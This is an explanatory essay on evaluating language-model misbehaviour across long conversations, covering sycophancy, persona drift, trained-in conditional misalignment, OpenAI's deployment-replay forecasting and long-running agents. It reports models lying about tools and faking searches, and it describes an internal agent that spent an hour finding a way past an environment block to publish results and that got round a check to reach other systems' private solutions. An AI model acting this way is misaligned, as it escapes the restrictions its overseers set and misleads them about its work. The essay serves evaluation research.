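Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tracked models' positions over five replies. They tested 17 models on their benchmark, SYCON Bench, which has 500 conversations. In the 100 debates, they assigned the model a side and had the user send the same message four times, disagreeing without giving an argument. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply kept to the assigned side.

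Hong and colleagues recorded when the model first left its side and how many times it changed sides. Out of a possible four changes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 2.63, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1.94 and GPT-4o 0.08. Departures and returns alternate, so a conversation with three changes includes at least one return. An average of 2.63 changes means the Qwen model returned to its side at least 0.8 times per conversation on average. An evaluator who recorded only the first departure would miss these returns and might conclude that the model had changed its position permanently.

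They also report how often some models kept the assigned position after one objection. Among debates in which the first reply took the assigned side, the second reply still took it in 14.5% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 45% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 99% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Holding firm is right in these debates because the user never gives a reason, but a model should change its position when a user offers valid new evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 55 conversations in which the user does so, counted GPT-5.6 Luna's changes in the same way, and found a change of position in 25. A reader who treated every change as sycophancy would count those 25 against the model.

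Repeating one message four times also differs from an ordinary disagreement, in which people respond to what they have just read. *SPINE* (2026) tries to reproduce this back-and-forth by generating each objection from the model's previous reply, in conversations of up to 25 turns.

### When users object

A model can change its answer to a question even when no one objects, so comparing paired answers from before and after an objection still requires a control. An evaluator can copy each conversation after the first answer, then send an objection in one copy and a neutral message, such as a request to restate the answer, in the other. If 15% of right answers become wrong after the objection and 4% after the neutral message, the objection accounts for 11 percentage points.

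Evaluators usually object to every answer in a test, while real users choose when to object. Suppose an objection turns 15% of right answers wrong and 50% of wrong answers right. If users object to everything, a model with 80% accuracy loses 12 percentage points and gains 10, ending at the 78% in the earlier example. If they object to only 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, it loses 1.2 points and gains 5, ending at 83.8%. The model's harm and recovery rates are the same in both cases. To predict its accuracy in use, evaluators would also need to know how often users object to right answers and to wrong ones, which they can learn only from records of real conversations.

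## Claims that a model enters a state and stays there

A chatbot that abandons a correct answer after an objection may return to it one message later. But some people claim that once a model slips into a certain character, topic or harmful reply, it stays there for the rest of the conversation. An early claim of this kind came with an argument but no transition data.

### The Waluigi argument

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Cleo Nardo argued that a chatbot can slip from its intended character into the opposite one more easily than it can return. The name comes from Waluigi, Luigi's rival in Nintendo's video games.

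Language models first learn to predict text, much of it from the internet. Nardo therefore treats a chatbot's output as a weighted mixture of all the characters who could have produced the conversation so far, with weights that change after each new line roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In Nardo's example, a character called Bob has declared that croissants are terrible. Bob may really hate them (the "luigi"), or he may love them and be hiding it from a government that bans them (the "waluigi"). The argument then has four premises:

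1. The mixture contains both characters from the start, because a waluigi who is pretending produces the same lines as a luigi.
2. At every step there is some chance of a line that only the waluigi would produce, such as praise for croissants.
3. One such line removes the luigi from the mixture permanently.
4. No line removes the waluigi, because a waluigi can produce anything that a luigi can.

Nardo tentatively concluded that waluigis are "attractor states" and that a chatbot will turn into one if the conversation is long enough.

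The argument requires that the probability of entering the waluigi state does not shrink towards zero and that the probability of leaving it is exactly zero, which would make it an absorbing state. Suppose the entry probability is 0.1% per reply. With no exits, 63% of conversations have entered the state after 1,000 replies, and all of them eventually will. If the exit probability is 1% per reply, the share of conversations in the state levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%.

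Nardo's evidence that a model does not leave the waluigi state was a published list of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, became rude or hostile. In these examples it never became polite again. But the list collected bad behaviour, so it was less likely to include a conversation with one rude reply and a quick recovery. The evidence is also hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. If a waluigi can be polite at any time, some polite replies should follow the rude ones.

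### Objections to the argument

Readers of the post challenged the entry probability first. One supposed that a luigi always outputs the letter A, that a waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and that each starts with a weight of one half. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi. After *n* As in a row, the waluigi's weight is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and the chance that the next letter is B is half of that. This chance is 25% for the first letter, 1.5% after five As and 0.05% after ten. It shrinks so fast that half of all conversations never contain a B, however long they last. The hazard declines for the same reason as in the mixture of easy and hard tasks, since the conversations still without a B are increasingly those with a luigi.

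Another reader replied that a language model can use only a limited amount of text at once, so old evidence drops out. If the model sees only its last ten letters, the waluigi's weight can't fall below 1/1,025, and a B will eventually appear. This reader also assumed that a waluigi outputs only Bs after its first B.

The state is absorbing only because of that extra assumption. If the waluigi keeps choosing A or B at random, it will eventually produce ten As in a row. The last B is then out of view, and the luigi's weight returns to 1,024/1,025. The short memory therefore makes leaving the state inevitable, as well as entering it. A run of ten As takes 2,046 letters on average to appear, and the next B takes another 2,050, so the chatbot spends about half its time in each condition.

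In the discussion, Nardo gave up the claim that the change is inevitable and called waluigis "approximately-absorbing". A model has a small probability of leaving an approximately absorbing state, and arguments about fictional characters cannot determine how small. Other states, such as repeating one word endlessly, could also be approximately absorbing.

Other readers doubted that exits are rare. Stories also contain good characters who pretend to be bad, so a user might bring Sydney back to good behaviour by treating its hostility as an act that it can now drop. Nardo answered that such double agents probably have little weight in the mixture and would still hand out forbidden information. One reader got a harmful reply from ChatGPT, then asked for more and found that it behaved normally, though this was not a rigorous test.

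Someone then asked why that refusal counts as the luigi's return, when it could come from a waluigi pretending again. If good behaviour never counts as an exit, "never left" is true by definition, whatever the transcript contains. An evaluator can avoid this by defining the states by the model's outputs, such as "harmful reply" and "refusal".

Training could also change both probabilities. Nardo argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, can't eliminate waluigis that behave well while the raters are watching. One reader objected that waluigis would still misbehave more often than luigis, so the ratings would count against them. Another proposed training on dialogues in which the assistant never turns into a waluigi, which should lower the entry probability, or corrects itself after a small lapse, which should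 raise the exit probability.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a measured case in its system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and later used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

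The card also counts words and emojis in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, "eternal" in 99.5% and a folded-hands emoji in 42.5%. These figures include a transcript if the word or emoji occurs anywhere in it, so they do not give the share of conversations in the blissful state at any particular turn. One transcript contained a spiral emoji 2,725 times, so averages across transcripts are also a poor guide to a typical conversation.

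Later descriptions have sometimes merged the two stages. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts the share of conversations that reach the state at about 100%. The card gives a figure that high only for the early talk of consciousness, and describes the spiritual themes as appearing in "most" conversations.

Anthropic found the same state in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of those interactions entered it within 50 turns, which corresponds to a constant probability of 0.28% per turn. For more than half of the self-conversations to enter it within 30 turns, the constant probability would have to be at least 2.3%, about eight times as high. The real probability probably varied in both settings, since the self-conversations moved through stages, but the gap shows how much entry depended on what the model was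 doing.

The most common topic also depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web page summarising a later round of the test, covers seven Claude models with 200 conversations each. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%), while Claude Opus 4.6 most often discussed performativity and Claude Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself. The 35% for Opus 4 is far below the 100% of transcripts that contained the word "consciousness" in the earlier test, partly because a transcript can contain the word without consciousness being its main topic.

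Single prompts would almost certainly have missed the pattern. In Anthropic's sample transcript, the first message is a friendly greeting that proposes some topics. A fresh-context test might have detected the interest in consciousness, but the spiritual language came much later. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual language appeared, so most of these conversations entered a true absorbing state, "ended", without reaching the blissful one. A test of a single reply could detect the blissful state only if it started from a recorded history, for example at turn 20.

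The card gives no count of how often conversations left the state. The order of the themes suggests that conversations entered it much more often than they left, but 30 turns give them little time to leave. If a conversation entered the state at turn 20 and had a 5% chance of leaving at each later turn, it would have a 60% chance of staying until turn 30. The state would look permanent in most such conversations, even though the average stay would last only 20 turns.

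The set-up also had no human user to change the subject. Each copy received only the other's messages, so a blissful message from one became the prompt for the other. A human user who received a page of spiral emoji would probably ask about something else. Any persistence in these conversations is therefore a property of the pair of models, and one model talking with an ordinary user could be much less persistent.

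### Drift from the assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift turn by turn using activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it produces text. They told three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each character. For each model, they subtracted the average across the characters from the average for its normal behaviour to get a direction, the "assistant axis". A reply's position along this axis indicates how closely the model's activations resemble those of its usual assistant role.

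Other AI models then played users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Each kind had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant role in coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened with all three tested models and all three models that played users.

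Each point on the published curves is an average over all the conversations that lasted to that turn. A steady fall could mean that every conversation drifts a little at each turn, or that more and more conversations have each made one sudden jump. The average can also change because shorter conversations drop out. Only the individual trajectories can distinguish these cases.

Lu and colleagues analysed 15,000 user messages to find out what moves a model along the axis. The content of a message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest user message than on where the model was before. If so, a model stays in the drifted state mainly because the user keeps sending the same kind of message.

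The regressions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In a therapy-like conversation, nearly every message is about feelings, so the latest message is similar to the earlier ones. It would therefore predict a position far from the assistant role even if the model would have stayed there after a change of subject. Lu and colleagues note that user messages depend on the earlier conversation. Adding the model's previous position to the regression would help. A stronger test would be to insert a coding question late in a therapy-like conversation and measure the model's position in its next reply.

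One of their case studies comes close to this test. The user's first message told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model's position dropped as it answered unethical requests. Questions about the character's background moved it further from its usual range. Requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back into that range. When Lu and colleagues then asked for help obtaining a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated attempts, whereas it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

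This is direct evidence that ordinary requests can bring a model out of a bad state within a conversation. However, it is only one conversation, and half of the replies were still harmful after the model's position on the axis had returned to normal. The position and the behaviour are therefore separate states, and leaving one doesn't guarantee leaving the other.

A larger experiment also found an imperfect link between how far a model's reply was from the assistant role and how often its next reply was harmful. The models played a role in the first turn and received an unrelated harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant role, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. When the first reply was close to the assistant role, the second was very rarely harmful. But models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models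 playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

In another case study, a user insisted that Qwen was conscious. The model drifted away from the assistant role, did not return to it, and began to encourage the user's delusions. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages while keeping the model's activations within their normal range, it no longer encouraged the delusions, so the drift seems to have contributed to the harm. But because the user never changed the subject, we can't tell from this conversation how easily the model would have returned to the assistant role.

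All three models are much less capable than the strongest current systems and did no reasoning before they replied, and the users were simulated. The drift may go in a similar direction in other settings, but its speed and the chance of return would need new measurements.

### One unsafe output repeated to the end

A model that stays in a drifted persona can still vary its replies. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (Kasu, Lukas and Poppi, 2026) reports a narrower kind of persistence in 15-turn dialogues where one model tries to persuade another to provide dangerous information. The target can settle on one unsafe output and repeat it for the rest of the dialogue.

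Scoring only the final turn would label such a dialogue unsafe, but it would do the same for a dialogue in which the target refused 14 times and then gave in. It would label a dialogue safe if the target gave harmful answers for ten turns and then recovered. If each of the 15 turns is either safe or unsafe, there are 32,768 possible sequences, and half of them end in an unsafe turn.

Some dialogues would stay unsafe to the end even if targets recovered fairly often. A target that first fails at turn 5 and has a 10% chance of recovering at each later turn will stay unsafe through turn 15 in 35% of cases. Any estimate of persistence from these dialogues would apply only to a target under continuing pressure, because the attacker never stops asking.

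### Common, easily entered, rarely left and never left

People who call a state an attractor may mean that it is common, easily entered, rarely left or never left. None of the first three claims implies another, and a state that is never left can still be rare in conversations of ordinary length. The table gives four hypothetical models that all start outside the state.

| | Entry per turn | Exit per turn | Conversations that enter within 30 turns | In the state at turn 30 | Long-run share |
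|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the long run | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 2.9% | 50% |
| Easily entered | 10% | 90% | 96% | 10% | 10% |
| Rarely left | 0.01% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.26% | 1% |
| Never left | 0.01% | 0 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 100% |

The last two models are almost equally likely to be in the state at turn 30, although one eventually spends 1% of its time there and the other all of it. An evaluator who had only totals would need a very large number of 30-turn conversations to tell the two models apart.

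Each claim needs its own evidence:

- **Common:** the share of turns spent in the state, from a representative sample of real conversations with a label for every turn. A count of transcripts that ever mention a theme will be too high.
- **Easily entered:** the turn at which each run first enters, with the number of runs still outside the state at every turn.
- **Rarely left:** the number of exits, divided by the number of turns in the state from which the evaluator could have observed one.
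- **Never left:** a reason why exit is impossible, such as the loss of the only copy of a file. Observation alone can only put a limit on the exit probability.

Suppose a model has the same chance of leaving the state on every turn. If that chance were 1%, the probability of seeing no exit in 300 turns would be about 5%. An evaluator who observes 300 turns in the state without an exit can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the chance of leaving is below about 1% per turn. The average stay could still be only a little over 100 turns.

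Thirty conversations with ten turns each in the state would supply the 300 turns, but they would miss exits that become likely only later, for example when a model has run out of variations on a theme. Some runs must therefore continue long after the model enters the state, and the analysis must account for runs that end before an exit is seen. The labels must also be very accurate, because if exits are rare, grading errors could easily produce more false exits than there are true ones.

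Longer runs still measure persistence only under the conditions of those runs. To find out whether a model can be brought out of a state, an evaluator could copy a conversation soon after the model enters it and continue the copies in different ways. Some copies would receive more messages of the same kind, some a practical question on a new subject, and some a direct correction. If the model left the state at the next turn in 3% of the first group and 60% of the second, the user's messages would be the main reason it stayed. If it hardly ever left in any group, the state would be persistent in the stronger sense that it continued despite a new subject or a correction.

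The copies should then continue for many more turns, because a model that has left the state may enter it again more easily than a model that was never in it. Comparing how likely each is to enter the state would show whether a successful correction lasts or has to be repeated.

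## Forecasting deployment rates by replaying conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often it will misbehave with real users. OpenAI estimates this by taking conversations that people had with an earlier model and having the new model write one reply in each. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called Deployment Simulation, and compares its forecasts with the model's behaviour after release.

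### One new reply in an old conversation

OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and deletes everything after each one, including the earlier model's reply. The new model, or candidate, then writes its own reply. A grading model ignores the earlier turns and checks this reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tools.

OpenAI uses the share of new replies that show a given misbehaviour as the forecast of its rate after release. It then applies the same graders to the candidate's real replies once people are using it. A separate automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list.

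The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before replying. All come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments and those from business accounts, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.

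### The overall rate as a weighted sum

The method works because an overall rate is a weighted sum over histories, where a history is everything in the conversation up to the user's latest message. If *w*(*h*) is the share of replies that follow history *h*, and *c*(*h*) is the conditional rate of misbehaviour after it, then:

overall rate = *w*(*h*₁)*c*(*h*₁) + *w*(*h*₂)*c*(*h*₂) + …

Random sampling gives every kind of history its correct weight, without anyone having to list the kinds, and the candidate's replies supply the conditional rates. A test made only of difficult prompts measures some of the conditional rates but gets the weights wrong. The table shows a hypothetical case:

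| Kind of history | Share of real messages | Older model's rate | Candidate's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 95% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Research using web search | 4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Attempts to get harmful content | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| All messages | 100% | 0.034% | 0.044% |

A test that used only the third kind of history would show the rate halving, from 2% to 1%, but the overall rate would rise by about 30% because the candidate does worse at research, which is four times as common.

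OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.4 produced unsafe replies to 21% of the challenging prompts about harassment, but harassment occurred in 63 of every 100,000 replies in deployment, a rate about 330 times lower.

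### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the replays could predict which misbehaviours would become more or less common. They could compare the replays with Challenging Prompts in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of disallowed content over three launches. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

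Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were on extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the test could not predict whether the deployment rate would rise or fall. The replays made one error, predicting a fall in sexual content for GPT-5.2 when the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

The 92% figure covers only large changes, and nobody can tell before release which changes will be large. Across all 27 cases, the replays were right 20 times (74%) and Challenging Prompts 16 times (59%). The 92% figure also comes from a small sample of 13 cases. Even if they were independent, its 95% confidence interval would start at about 64%.

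Whether a rate will rise or fall from one model to the next is easier to predict than the rate itself, because the prediction compares two simulated rates and any bias they share cancels out. For hateful content, the replays gave 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The real rates were 17.8 and 39.0, so both estimates were too low, but the replays correctly predicted an increase.

### Predicting the rate

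OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, gives a median error of 1.5 times. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some of the errors for GPT-5.4 were much larger:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
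|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the replay forecast the new rate to within about 4%. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

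The replays' median error of 1.5 times is about the same as the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2, across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The replays were more useful when rates changed. Their forecasts were closer to the actual rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

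The same caution applies to the 0.91 correlation that Williams and colleagues report between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so forecasts that only put them in roughly the right order would still correlate highly with the real rates.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were registered before the researchers saw the results. They registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real deployment rates until the next day.

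The researchers had also registered the hypothesis that the replays would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's real rates would. The results did not support it. The replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but slightly less accurate on average, measured by a score based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts.

The replays did better against Challenging Prompts, beating it on six of nine kinds of content (*p* = 0.047). However, Williams and colleagues found errors in their analysis after seeing the real rates, and they no longer treat this result as a confirmed prediction. Correcting one of the errors improved the Challenging Prompts forecasts. With the uncorrected figures, the replays had won on eight of nine (*p* = 0.006).

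OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a replay of 200,000 conversations, yet a service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce about 500 examples of it daily.

### High rates in particular contexts

An overall rate can be close to zero even if one of the conditional rates behind it is high. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced this pattern deliberately in *Conditional misalignment*. They started from an earlier finding that training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Diluting the bad examples with harmless ones seems to remove the problem.

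Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They sampled 100 answers to each question and repeated the training several times. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. They then added a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, that told the model to write its answer as Python text. The instruction was harmless in itself but resembled the insecure code in the training data. With this prompt, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%.

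A second experiment used recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

Some triggers are easy to overlook. An earlier study found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on the same data and found almost no misalignment when they asked ordinary questions, but 7.1% of the answers were misaligned when they framed the questions as material for a class.

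The researchers point out that these experiments are small and artificial. The eight questions were also chosen to expose misalignment, so ordinary messages might have much lower rates in the same contexts. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples reduced GPT-4o's rate with the Python instruction to 0.41%, still about ten times its rate without the instruction.

A replay can find such a context if it is common enough. Suppose the trigger appears in 0.1% of real messages and produces misbehaviour 22.3% of the time. The trigger then adds about 22 bad replies per 100,000. A replay of 200,000 conversations would include about 200 with the trigger and 45 bad replies, whereas a fixed set of questions without the trigger would find none. If the trigger appeared in one message in a million, the replay would probably miss it.

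Even when a replay includes the trigger, the overall rate does not show that the misbehaviour is concentrated. An evaluator has to break the rate down by the kind of conversation history. Concentration matters over many steps because a system prompt normally stays in place for the whole conversation, so a few conversations carry a high risk from the start while most carry almost none. Companies that build products on a model usually set such prompts through the API, and Williams and colleagues excluded API traffic.

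### Histories from the wrong model

A replay combines the candidate's conditional rates with the older model's histories. If *w*ₒ and *w*ₙ are the shares of each history in conversations with the old and new models, and *c*ₙ is the candidate's conditional rate, then:

- the forecast is the sum of *w*ₒ(*h*)*c*ₙ(*h*) over all histories
- the real rate is the sum of *w*ₙ(*h*)*c*ₙ(*h*)

The weights can differ because people use the new model for different things, or because its replies change how conversations continue. A replay stops after one reply, so it cannot show how the conversation would have continued.

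Suppose 0.1% of the older model's histories end just after it misbehaved. One candidate misbehaves in 0.59% of replies, whatever came before. Another misbehaves in 0.5% of replies after a good reply and 90% after a bad one. A replay gives a forecast of about 0.59% for both, since 99.9% × 0.5% + 0.1% × 90% ≈ 0.59%.

The forecast is right for the first candidate. The second candidate will often produce the bad histories that were rare with the older model. If its conversations start well and last five replies, 1.3% of its replies will be bad, more than twice the forecast. If they last 50 replies, 4.0% will be bad, nearly seven times the forecast.

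Williams and colleagues call their method a "single-turn approximation" and acknowledge that it may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers also measured how using an older model's conversation histories had affected the forecasts. They had GPT-5.4 write new replies in old GPT-5.2 conversations and in its own, then compared the two rates. If the histories had been the only source of error, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The biggest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in the software that generated the replies or in how tools behaved.

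This is good evidence that the borrowed histories introduced limited error into the overall rates in ChatGPT. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models, and a rate pooled over all messages could hide a larger error in long conversations. Williams and colleagues also warn against applying the result to a model with a sudden, large jump in capability over its predecessor.

The replays could give some information about persistence if graders also labelled the last assistant reply in each history. GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 56 of every 100,000 replies, so at most about 112 of 200,000 histories would have harassment in that last reply. One or two would have extremist content. The candidate would also be continuing another model's misbehaviour, and it might recognise that it had not written that text.

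OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations to check whether replays look like tests to the model. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with about 99% or more of OpenAI's traditional test runs. But the replays continued GPT-5.2's own conversations, so the result does not show whether a model would notice that another model had written its earlier turns.

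### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Research on imitation learning shows how much a long run can differ from a test on someone else's histories. The program learns a task by copying an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game, and practises only in situations that the expert reached. Once the program is steering, its own decisions determine what it encounters next, and a single mistake can put the car somewhere the expert never went.

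Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can therefore compound, and proved a limit on the extra cost that grows with the square of the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument. Suppose the program makes an error with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and after its first error it is lost and gets every later step wrong. The chance that the first error comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it causes *H* − *t* + 1 bad steps in a task of *H* steps. Adding these up gives:

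expected errors = *H* − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ)/ε

With an error probability of 1% and a task of 100 steps, the expected number of errors is about 37. A program with a steady 1% error rate would average one. The next table adds a program that makes its first error in the same way but has a 20% chance of recovering at every later step:

| Steps in the task | Steady 1% error rate | Lost, with a 20% chance of recovery per step | Lost for good |
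|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 47 | 901 |

A test that used only the expert's situations would give all three programs an error rate of 1%. This rate is an entry probability, and the test does not measure exit. For short tasks, the errors of the program that never recovers grow roughly with the square of the task's length, because a longer task gives it more chances to make a first error and more steps in which to continue making errors. For long tasks the growth slows, because the number of errors cannot exceed the number of steps.

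In a replay, the older model takes the place of the expert because it supplied the histories. The comparison is imperfect because developers do not necessarily train the candidate to copy the older model, and a chatbot that has made one mistake can still answer the next question well. The figure of 37 is therefore a warning about what is possible and should not be used to forecast errors in chat. It shows that a low rate on histories the candidate did not produce cannot guarantee a low rate over a long run without evidence that the candidate recovers from its mistakes.

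Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to hand control from the expert to the program gradually during training, so that the program also practised in situations it had caused. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), this can keep the number of mistakes roughly proportional to the length of the task. An evaluator can do the equivalent by letting the candidate continue from its own replies, which means simulating the user or the tools that respond to it.

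### Agents with simulated tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times during a task, and an unreleased model could do damage if those calls reached working systems. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents.

The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, the researchers showed a judging model one real and one simulated version of the same turn and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had none of this extra information and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

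The coding-agent tests come closer to measuring behaviour over many steps than the chat replays do. One turn by a coding agent can include many tool calls, so the candidate's early actions can affect its later ones. But the published results are rates per turn, and don't show how often the agent starts or stops misbehaving within a turn. The original run also becomes less useful to the simulator as the candidate departs from it, which is when the candidate's own actions matter most.

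Fooling a judge is also a weaker test than predicting misbehaviour. OpenAI ran a more direct check by having GPT-5.4 redo turns from its own runs, and the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones, within the margin of error. This supports the simulated tools, but it does not test forecasts for a new model, because the histories came from GPT-5.4 itself.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI relied less on the older model by taking some of the histories from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, mostly in minor ways. Misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level occurred in 0.01% of turns for both models, and misbehaviour at the highest level never occurred.

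The same system card covers tests of mental health conversations in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. The model's own replies shape these histories, but the simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the mix of histories differs from that in ordinary use. To get a realistic mix of histories shaped by the model's own replies, the simulated users would need to behave like ordinary users.

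### Checks on public data and newer models

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the resulting forecasts with real deployment rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

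The errors were about 37 times as large for the six misbehaviours most connected with agents as for the rest. WildChat contains few agentic conversations, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. It therefore provides little evidence about long tasks, even where it predicts the overall rate of a chat misbehaviour well.

Sheahan and Carroll also helped develop Deployment Simulation, so this was not an independent check. OpenAI used the method again in its system card for GPT-5.6, on both ChatGPT and internal traffic. No one appears to have published a comparison of the forecasts for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 with the real rates after release. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only model for which researchers are known to have fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcome and then published the comparison.

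## Long-running agents and failures that tests missed

Replaying a single turn can't reveal a failure that takes an agent hours to reach. In 2026, OpenAI found such failures in an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited, monitored use inside the company exposed unwanted behaviour that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, added tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

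### Failures during internal use

In one case, OpenAI told the model to share its results only inside the company. The model instead followed the task's public instructions, which asked for an open submission. Its environment was supposed to block this, but the model searched for about an hour until it found a way out. Earlier models had given up. In another case, the model looked for other systems' private solutions to its problem and got round a check that had blocked its first attempt.

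A model that keeps trying is riskier than one that gives up, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of working. A model that tries once gets past it in 1% of runs, and a model that tries 100 times does so in about 63%. A test that ends after the first attempt would give both models the same score.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, which is another reason a short test would miss some of the risk. Training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer.

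OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should reflect "the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment". The distribution is the mix of tasks and situations, which Deployment Simulation takes from real conversations. The horizon length is how long the runs last.

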